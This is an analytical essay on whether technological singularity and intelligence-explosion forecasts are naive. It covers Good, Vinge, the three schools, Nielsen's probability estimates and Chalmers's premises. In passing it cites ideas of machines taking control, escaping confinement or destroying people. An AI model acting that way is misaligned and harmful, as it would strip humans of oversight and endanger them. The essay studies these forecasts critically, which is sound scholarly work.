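# Singularity scenarios: whether they are naive, and how to assess them fairly

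## What singularity scenarios claim and why critics call them naive

A singularity scenario is a forecast in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives progress so fast that it transforms society within years or less. Most versions depend on a feedback loop in which people build AI that is good at AI research, and each AI then helps to build a better one faster. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for decades it was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a few online communities. It is now a common topic in the AI industry. In his introduction to a sceptical guest essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the blogger Noah Smith describes a widespread belief in a "fast takeoff" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists. Smith writes in a later piece of his own, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence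 explosion?* (2026), that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event, and he doubts that it is the right discussion to have.

Critics have long called these forecasts naive, but they have meant at least six different things by it. Evidence that bears on one is often useless for assessing another.

### Good, Vinge and the singularitarians

In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, also lists a 1959 text by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology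 that changed human life ever faster, until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

Good gave the argument its lasting form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers identifies this passage as the source of the phrase "intelligence explosion". The early steps are nearly true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on the last step, from machines that design better machines to an explosion. That step holds only if the improvements keep coming and each is large or quick enough to make up for any growth in the difficulty of finding the next. Good assumed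 that these conditions would be met, writing that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He predicted that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

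Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the singularity a subject in its own right. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his first printed piece on it as appearing in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He gave a fuller account ten years later at a symposium sponsored in part by a NASA research centre. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) named four routes to intelligence greater than human: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades, so Vinge expected the singularity within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. Vinge responded with specific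 dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He relied on an analogy to predict how fast change would come next. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, in which each change is tested in the real world. People can test changes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such tests at much higher speeds would be as far from people as people are from animals, and that existing models of the world would then stop working. He thought nobody could prevent this, because any government that banned an advance in automation would only give someone else the advantage. He also said that if he was wrong, hardware trends would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and the world would be left with very powerful machines that never became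 aware.

A small movement took up the idea. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an entry on a discussion site close to the movement, Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" for a person who expects a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed it to a person who thinks a singularity is desirable and works to bring it about. He insisted that the event would be "natural, non-mystical" and hoped it would bring endless life and growth for every human being, but he granted that superintelligent machines might have no fondness for people and break them up for their atoms. Yudkowsky has since declared everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", so the *Principles* are better evidence of how the movement began than of what its members think today. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity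 Is Near* popularized the subject, also called himself a singularitarian, and some writers now use the word for anyone who forecasts a singularity.

### Three schools

People were using "singularity" in so many different senses that Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder, strong claim.

The first school, accelerating change, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that the acceleration follows smooth, usually exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

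Vinge's event horizon school holds that all progress so far has come from human brains, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as that mind. For example, anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

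Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school, which argues that if intelligence produces technology, and technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

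Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 is making a prediction that would be impossible under the strong event horizon claim. They are also assuming that smarter-than-human minds will not speed up the doubling, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

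A sound objection can therefore apply to only one school. The objection that exponential growth always runs into limits weakens forecasts that extrapolate dates from a curve, but an intelligence explosion needs no smooth curve and only has to continue for a while. If each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, that challenges the central idea of the intelligence explosion but not Vinge's core claim, which depends on minds smarter than ours existing and little on how fast they multiply. The complaint that nobody can call the future unknowable and then describe it applies to Vinge but hardly to Kurzweil.

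Some critics dismiss the whole subject because no real quantity can reach infinity in a finite time, but Sandberg (2009) notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that few if any advocates think progress will do so. He also describes a scenario that needs no acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, Y = a + bt, from a very low start. Observers notice little while Y is far below X, because they are bad at telling apart degrees of intelligence below the human level. When the line crosses the narrow human range, the machines seem to leap ahead. Proof that AI progress is steady would therefore not rule out such an apparent leap.

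Informed people do confuse the schools. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil.

### The modern scenario in three steps

Current versions descend mostly from the third school, and they use three terms that are easy to confuse. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. An intelligence explosion is a speed-up of AI progress that results from this process, with years of advances compressed into months or less. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion if each round of improvement is slow or small.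 Superintelligence could in principle arrive without either, through ordinary human research.

Some authors use the term recursive self-improvement more strictly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) requires a system to improve its own capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. The paper adopts a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is software that only changes its own code, as some viruses do. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement upgrades the method itself. The paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong form. People in the AI industry often use the term more loosely, to describe a whole company improving itself as its staff and AI systems share the research.

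In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) summarises what many people in AI safety now believe: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. This section divides the argument slightly differently, into three steps.

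- The automation step: AI becomes able to do most or all of the work of AI research.
- The feedback step: automated research speeds up AI progress enough to produce systems far beyond human ability.
- The transformation step: such systems change the economy and society very quickly.

Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, had already divided Vinge's argument in much the same way, though his first step was AI of human-level intelligence in general. That difference matters for forecasts like the one in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he thinks current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot do his video editor's job. He expects AI to master AI research early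 because the field, like mathematics, offers many results that a machine can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He then expects AI to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that progress to lead to general competence.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. AI might do all the thinking in a laboratory but still have to wait weeks for experiments to finish. Superintelligence might exist for a long time without speeding up the construction of power stations or the approval of medicines. Williams uses the term "responsible" sceptics for people who accept rapid progress in AI but doubt how fast and how large its effects will be. Much of the present dispute is between these sceptics and the believers.

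### Six meanings of "naive"

The oldest complaint is that believers extend curves blindly. Sandberg gives the standard alternative, logistic growth, X′ = g(K − X)X, where X is the stock of knowledge, K is the maximum possible knowledge, and g sets the pace of growth. The curve looks exponential while X is small and flattens near K, so early data cannot show whether growth is exponential or logistic. The complaint is stronger where a trend that believers extended slowed before reaching the predicted point. It is weaker if a trend holds for years after the forecast is published, especially if it holds through changes in the underlying technology and there is a known reason for it to continue. Scenarios based on feedback need a further test because they predict that growth will rise above the old trend.

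Other critics accept the trends but say that believers overlook bottlenecks, meaning inputs or tasks that nobody can speed up and that limit overall progress. *Against The Singularity* examines a calculation that some advocates have used. They start with computing speed doubling every two years. Once AI does the research, each doubling takes two years of the AI's own time, which passes faster as computers speed up. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Critics reply that progress does not depend on thinking alone. Zhang and colleagues report a related pattern in existing systems: a language model that criticises and rewrites its own answers stops improving after a few rounds, and more elaborate systems still rely on tests that people designed. The critics' claim could be tested in laboratories where automated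 research labour grows much faster than the supply of chips and experiments. If AI progress there barely speeds up, the critics have found a real limit on the feedback step, but if it speeds up in proportion to the labour, the limit is further off than they thought. The transformation step requires different evidence, chiefly how long earlier technologies took to spread and what delayed them.

Some critics object that the term "technological singularity" is too vague. Sandberg counted nine senses of it in the literature, including a moment when growth starts to slow, and reported that some critics wanted to drop the term. *The technological singularity definition* (2016) records doubts that it means anything at all. Academic definitions can be very broad. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation,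 without specifying how radically or how fast. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises the same objection to the newer term "recursive self-improvement", asking what the "self" refers to. The criticism is justified when an advocate switches between senses within a single argument. A forecast can avoid this problem by naming quantities, such as a rate of economic growth or the time between two levels of ability, so that believers and sceptics could agree afterwards on whether it came true.

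A clear forecast can still be impossible to refute, for instance because its date keeps moving, which was Platt's complaint to Vinge. Bringsjord et al. (2011) go further and analyse belief in the singularity in terms of fideism, the doctrine that one ought to hold certain momentous beliefs without evidence or even against it. These criticisms can be tested against the written record by checking whether forecasters said in advance what would count against them, and whether they lowered their confidence when it happened. Good and Vinge both gave dates, and Vinge also listed the signs of failure. The strong event horizon claim is more open to this criticism, because if nobody can predict the future, there is no prediction to check.

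A forecaster who calls an event certain may be naively overconfident even if the event has a fair chance of happening. Some believers concede the point. David Wood says in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* that his business card describes him as a singularitarian. He coined the term "singularity shadow" for the hostility that the subject provokes, and Chace reports in *Taking back control of the singularity* that Wood blames it largely on over-confident predictions about timescales and outcomes. Nielsen applies the charge to both camps, since a person who gives a very low probability also claims to understand a great deal about how minds and machines work. Track records are the natural test of overconfidence. Events to which a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance should happen about nine times in ten, and a critic's confident "never" should be scored the same way.

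The last charge is that people believe in the singularity because they want to, or because it does for them what religion does for others. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross, in *Three arguments against the singularity*, speaks of "the rapture of the nerds" and sums up his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist". The hopes in Yudkowsky's *Principles* show where the comparison comes from. In 2007, Yudkowsky used the name "Apocalyptism" for the dismissive picture of the subject as "geek religion". He blamed it on people who had read about the singularity at third hand and taken in none of the three schools' claims. Because the charge is about the causes of a belief, the evidence has to show whether believers revise their views when the facts change, and whether people who dread the outcome expect it as readily as people who long for it. Even a clear finding that hope drives the belief would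 not settle whether AI can automate AI research.

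## The difference between a strong claim and a plausible one

A singularity scenario can be poorly supported as a prediction and well supported as a possibility, because a prediction needs more evidence. Someone who predicts that AI will transform the world by 2032 has to show that the automation, feedback and transformation steps will all happen by then. Someone who says only that this has a real chance of happening needs some positive reason to expect each step, and no known obstacle that rules one out. Suppose a critic points out that AI research may depend on experiments that take months to run. The prediction is inadequately supported until somebody answers this objection, but the scenario is still plausible because the critic has not shown that the experiments will delay progress.

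### Possible, plausible, likely, near certain

People who argue about the singularity often shift between four levels of confidence. An outcome is possible if nothing known about logic or physics forbids it, which is true of many things that will never happen. It is plausible if its probability is high enough to matter for decisions. That threshold depends on the stakes, so a one per cent chance is a lot for a catastrophe but very little for a late train. An outcome is likely if its probability is above 50 per cent, and near certain if people can sensibly plan as though it will happen, which requires a probability of perhaps 95 per cent or more.

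The computer scientist Scott Aaronson distinguished these levels in *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's 2005 book. He granted that people might build superintelligent machines and upload their brains to computers within a century. But he thought this was less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and that it didn't justify neglecting war, poverty or climate change.

A confident dismissal is a strong claim too. In September 2026, several employees of the AI company Anthropic wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. To support that claim, a critic would have to identify a limit in the companies' methods that more money, time and invention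 cannot overcome. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system, but that does not show that it can't be built.

Many sceptics reply that the burden of proof lies with those making the extraordinary claim, and the philosopher David Thorstad applies the same standard to the intelligence explosion. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts this rule but argues that "transformative AI in the next few decades" is less extraordinary than it sounds. By transformative AI he means AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future. In a summary of his case on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he added that specific arguments for a date after 2100 are close to nonexistent. This is a good answer to anyone who asserts that transformative AI is more than a century away. It has less force against people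 who withhold belief, since they have not named a date they would need to defend.

### Nielsen's calculation

Michael Nielsen tried to work out how low or high a reasonable person's probability could be. Nielsen published his essay in January 2011, long before AI could do any research. He took three events from Vinge:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far exceed human beings.
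- C: this transforms the world so much that the human era ends.

He defined the events so that C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. It follows that

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B supposing that A has happened. The equation is true by definition, so all the disagreement is about the numbers.

Nielsen asked which probabilities a person could assign without claiming knowledge that nobody has, rather than arguing for particular ones. To give A a probability of 0.01, for example, someone would need deep insight into how human thought works and why computers cannot match it. To give it 0.99, they would have to be sure that no unknown difficulty lies ahead and that civilisation will not suffer a major setback, which he thought at least a few per cent likely. He supported this caution with research on overconfidence, including a 1960 experiment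 in which people who were completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

He therefore allowed from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. He also gave narrower ranges for people with moderate views. Multiplying down each column gives the results.

| | Firm sceptic | Moderate, low end | Moderate, high end | Firm enthusiast |
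|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B, if A happens | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C, if B happens | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.512 | 0.729 |

The full range runs from 0.2 to about 73 per cent, and the moderate range from about 1 to 51 per cent. These ranges are so wide that we can't learn much from them about whether a singularity will happen. Nielsen was mainly interested in the low end. Even someone who takes the most sceptical value he allows at every step ends up at one chance in 500, which he thought was starting to become a serious possibility. When a commenter called it premature to put any probability on the singularity, he answered that people who call it nonsense are already giving it a very low probability, and that he had wanted to see whether they could justify that.

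The steps need restating now that AI does part of the work of AI research. Event A asks for more than the feedback step needs, and it is no longer a single event that either has or has not happened. Williams cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. METR thought that AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. So some feedback can begin before automation is complete, and the restated steps need thresholds:

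- By a stated date, AI does most or all of the work of AI research.
- If so, AI progress speeds up by a stated factor, for long enough to produce systems far beyond human ability.
- If so, the economy and society change by a stated amount within a stated number of years.

If the first of these steps becomes certain, the firm sceptic's figure rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent, and the low moderate figure rises from about 1 to 6 per cent. But a shorter forecast period lowers the figures. Nielsen's numbers covered a century, while many current forecasts cover a few years, and a probability for the longer period can't support a forecast for the shorter one. A person who gives each step a probability of 0.8 over a century, or 51 per cent combined, could consistently give each step 0.3 by 2032, or under 3 per cent combined.

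Partial automation also provides evidence that Nielsen did not have. If AI does half of a laboratory's research and progress there barely speeds up, we should lower p(B|A) well before anyone automates the other half.

### Can the method produce any answer?

The best objections to the essay are in its comment thread, where one anonymous commenter noticed that the answer depends on how many steps the author names. The commenter proposed an extra step between B and C, in which the new machines care about the physical world rather than withdrawing into virtual worlds of their own. If each half of the divided step gets the usual 0.2 to 0.9, the range for C given B becomes 0.04 to 0.81. This split adds no new evidence about machines, but it lowers the bottom of the whole range from 0.2 to 0.04 per cent.

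Nielsen replied that splitting a step in two cannot change a consistent answer, because the probabilities of the two parts must multiply to the original p(C|B). If the total falls, the person has set those probabilities too low. He suggested catching the mistake by putting the result into words. Suppose someone lists four further conditions that must be met before an intelligent machine, once built, can operate freely, and gives each a probability of one half. Together they come to one in sixteen, which implies a chance of more than 93 per cent that people who build such machines will keep them confined. Nielsen thought this absurd, because almost no important technology has stayed locked away for long. The commenter offered nuclear weapons as a partial exception, along with high-precision satellite positioning, which was restricted for a time.

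Nielsen was right about the mathematics, and his test is useful, but the objection weakens his case for the ranges. He chose 0.1 to 0.9 to express ignorance about a step, and he also chose the number of steps. He conceded that a more careful model might push p(A) below 0.1, although whenever he tried to build one he had to make an implausible assumption. Another commenter pointed out that the world might change enormously without B, because people could copy and speed up machines of human-level intelligence like any other software. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable. His equation omits this route, so its result is too low as an estimate of the chance that AI will transform the world.

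A second objection was that the method is too generous. If ignorance is enough to give a proposition a probability of a few per cent, the same should go for a teacup in orbit, or anything else nobody can disprove. Nielsen answered that an orbiting teacup is very unlikely but still far more likely than one in a million, since astronauts may take personal items with them. He was willing to give a teapot orbiting Saturn a tiny probability because he knew a good deal about how it would have to get there. Only a few spacecraft have gone to Saturn, engineers control their weight tightly, and the extra mass would show up whenever a craft adjusted its position.

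Most fanciful claims, such as that a teapot orbits the Sun, deserve low probabilities even when nobody knows anything about the mechanism, because each picks out one outcome from a vast number of alternatives. The claim that a particular company's AI will do AI research in March 2029 by a particular method is specific in much the same way, whereas many different histories would make it true that AI will one day do AI research.

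The philosopher David Kinney argues that anyone can build a small, workable probability model with an AI catastrophe as one of its outcomes, but that this does not justify the probabilities people take from it. He thinks interactions between intelligent creatures are too complex to predict meaningfully without elaborate modelling. If he is right, Nielsen's figures are better used to check whether a person's opinions are consistent than to estimate the future.

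### Pascal's scams

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital contracts, also distrusted the numbers, but he worried more about what people do with them. In a post quoted in *Probability* (2013), he warned against "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, which says that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. In Szabo's example, someone with one chance in 1,000 of winning $1 billion should, on a naive calculation, be willing to spend almost $1 million worth of effort on it.

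The calculation makes sense for a lottery, where the odds are known. Szabo argued that in real life a low estimate usually reflects poor evidence, and that people then have no practical way to tell one chance in 1,000 from one in a billion. A little more evidence could change the estimate by a large factor. In the example, lowering the probability from one in 1,000 to one in a billion cuts the value of the bet from $1 million to $1.

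Szabo confirmed that he had singularitarians in mind. In a LessWrong discussion of his post, *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, he explained why he would not say the same about asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact from actual orbits, engineers can simulate and test ways to deflect an asteroid, and further observations will refine those odds. He thought that most futuristic threats do not meet these standards and that the people who warn of them seldom propose observations that would help.

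Others in the discussion replied that Szabo had misdescribed his opponents. The Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky belonged to, had rejected arguments from tiny probabilities and said the dangers were quite probable. But as another participant noted, a reader who thinks the chance is tiny still faces Pascal's problem, however confident the institute is. One commenter suggested a better rule for spending money, that a project needs a "chance per cost better than the alternatives". Under that rule, work on AI would have to compete with asteroid searches and biosecurity.

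Small risks can justify action. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis estimates that crossing a road in Britain once without looking carries about an eight in a million risk of injury. People are still right to look, because the risk adds up over a lifetime and across a population. But Lewis could calculate his figure from counts of injured pedestrians, whereas Szabo was complaining about figures that had no such data behind them.

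Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a much larger number in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. The physicist Enrico Fermi once called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it, just as a patient with pneumonia would not consider a ten per cent chance of dying remote. Yudkowsky asks where Fermi got the ten per cent. The chain reaction turned out to be possible, so the reasoning that made it look improbable needed checking.

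Szabo's criticism is weaker today than when he made it. Researchers can now make the kind of observation he said was missing by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, though this is much weaker evidence of how quickly society would change. His main reason for dismissing general AI was itself a forecast that specialised programs would stay so far ahead that a general AI would arrive "extremely inferior" to existing software at any particular task. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with Claude, a general-purpose model.

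### Persuasive details and too many steps

Singularity scenarios often come as stories, and stories make events seem more probable than they are. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. Any flood that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second cannot be more probable. But the average estimate was 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood, and 2.2 per cent for the flood alone.

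Experts also commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high. The invasion gave the suspension a cause, which made it easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that scenarios are useful for showing that something could happen but can badly mislead people who use them to judge how probable it is.

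Yudkowsky applied the lesson to his own field in *Conjunction Fallacy*, inviting readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten details and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance. Vivid detail is therefore a reason to lower one's estimate of that exact story. But the general claim can still be true when the details are wrong, so refuting a few of them does not refute the feedback step.

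Some sceptics make the opposite error. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying these chances gives just under 2 per cent for the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him about 75 per cent. Passing the first four stages had shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver supposed, which should have raised his estimated chances at the later ones.

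In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's stages tends to make the scenario look too unlikely. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds about the later stages if the early ones went well, and they forget that there may be more than one route to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so each stage they add lowers the product, and a motivated sceptic will want to add more. Yudkowsky recommends never using this method.

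That advice goes too far. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the programmer Jeff Kaufman defended a calculation Yudkowsky had ridiculed, his estimate of the odds that freezing bodies for later revival would work. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he had wanted a high answer. He pointed out that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage, which works better than guessing the total. Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of the method failing. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

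*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the clearest example of the method's effect on AI forecasts. It defines transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and estimates the probability of each of ten conditions for it to arrive by 2043. AI developers must find the right algorithms (60 per cent), make machines learn faster than people (40 per cent) and run the machines for less than $25 an hour (16 per cent). Industry must build cheap, capable robots (60 per cent) and enough chips and power stations (46 per cent). The project must also avoid being derailed by regulation (70 per cent), a delay caused by AI itself (90 per cent), war (70 per cent), pandemics (90 per cent) and economic depression (95 per cent). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative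 AGI by 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low answer. To reach even 10 per cent, the ten figures would have to average about 79 per cent. But they say that they allowed for dependence between the steps, and that it does not always raise the final probability. For instance, if AGI seemed close, they would expect factories to be built faster, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war.

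Their defence is reasonable, but several of the low figures depend on the same assumption, that AI is unlikely to greatly speed up progress in hardware. Someone who disagrees would probably raise the figures for fast learning, running costs, and chips and power together. Setting those three at 80 per cent and leaving the other seven unchanged raises the estimate from 0.4 to about 7 per cent. So the estimate depends on a judgement about the feedback step that is easy to miss among ten separate numbers. The estimate also includes robots, which the transformation step may need but automated AI research does not.

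### What the sceptics concede

If no calculation can settle the matter, the remaining disagreement is about what the best arguments on each side establish. In November 2026, Williams, who leans towards scepticism, observed that each of the believers' three claims combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. For example, a person might agree that AI will increasingly improve AI but doubt that this will compress years of progress into months.

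He thinks responsible sceptics have good reasons for doubt, starting with the fact that changes as large and fast as the believers expect rarely happen. They don't claim that progress is about to stall, or assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. But in his view, their best arguments would show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual than the believers expect. None of these arguments is conclusive, so responsible sceptics have to allow that the believers might be right.

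The leading sceptical position fits this description. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that calling AI normal does not understate its impact, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent species.

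A sceptic can fairly answer Williams that it is easy to be right about the direction of change. Many people in 1900 correctly expected machines to do more of the world's work, but this hardly helped them decide what to do the following year. A singularity scenario differs from ordinary technological progress in its speed and scale. A government that prepares for an upheaval in three years and gets one spread over fifty will have prepared badly, even though the forecast was right about the direction.

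The believers' best reply is that a sceptic who accepts the direction of change can no longer dismiss the scenario as a fantasy. The remaining question is how fast a known process will run, and a sceptic who expects it to run slowly is also making a forecast. Sudden transformations are rare, which is a good reason to start with a low probability, but that rarity should count for less as evidence about this particular technology comes in. This reply seems strong enough to rule out confident dismissal, but it does nothing to show that the fast version is likely. That would take evidence about the speed of each step.

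### Questions to ask of any scenario

1. Which step does the evidence concern? A computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture says something about whether AI can do research, and very little about how soon hospitals or power companies will change.
2. What speed does the forecaster predict, in units that both sides could measure? "Explosive" is not a speed. A tenfold increase in the rate of AI progress, or economic growth of 20 per cent a year, would be.
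3. What probability does the forecaster give, and by what date? It also helps to ask how far one ordinary new finding would move the figure, since a number that could easily change a hundredfold is a poor basis for a large bet.
4. What would count against the forecast, and did the forecaster say so beforehand? Sceptics should answer this as well, by naming a result that would make them expect faster change.
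5. What follows if the scenario is only plausible? Some measures are worth taking at a probability of a few per cent, especially cheap ones, and Kinney notes that societies can make themselves more resilient without any specific prediction. Measures that impose large and certain costs need a better-supported probability, and they have to compete with other uses of the same money.

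## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Philosophers who write about the singularity have mostly argued over the feedback step. Good stated the case for it in a few sentences. In 2010 David Chalmers rewrote it as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom turned it into a question about rates of growth. David Thorstad has since argued that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave good enough reasons to expect growth as fast as an intelligence explosion requires.

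### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence purely by what a system does, so it makes no difference to his argument whether machines are conscious. The argument runs:

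1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be superintelligence. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much more cautious than most singularity scenarios. He also attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. A lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater, so Chalmers would be wrong if machines tried to build better machines and couldn't.

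Chalmers gives two reasons for premise 1. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to copy the workings of any machine. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, ought to manage it faster. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no program of the usual kind could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that both still allow the brain to be some kind of mechanism, and that people could build artificial systems that use the same kind. An opponent could still hold that something non-mechanical acts on the brain, which Chalmers thinks is unlikely but doesn't rule out.

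Premise 2 requires that people create AI by a method they can then improve to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but does not qualify, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain does not qualify either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to qualify, because developers could improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Today's systems come from machine learning, and developers have improved them in both ways many times, so this premise is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

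Premise 3 is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. After 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as people, which Chalmers suggests as a possible threshold for superintelligence. But suppose returns diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines then keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above the human level.

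The thesis concerns the size of each improvement, not how long it takes. Forty-nine generations would take 49 years at one a year and about four years at one a month. To justify "soon after", Chalmers has to add that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

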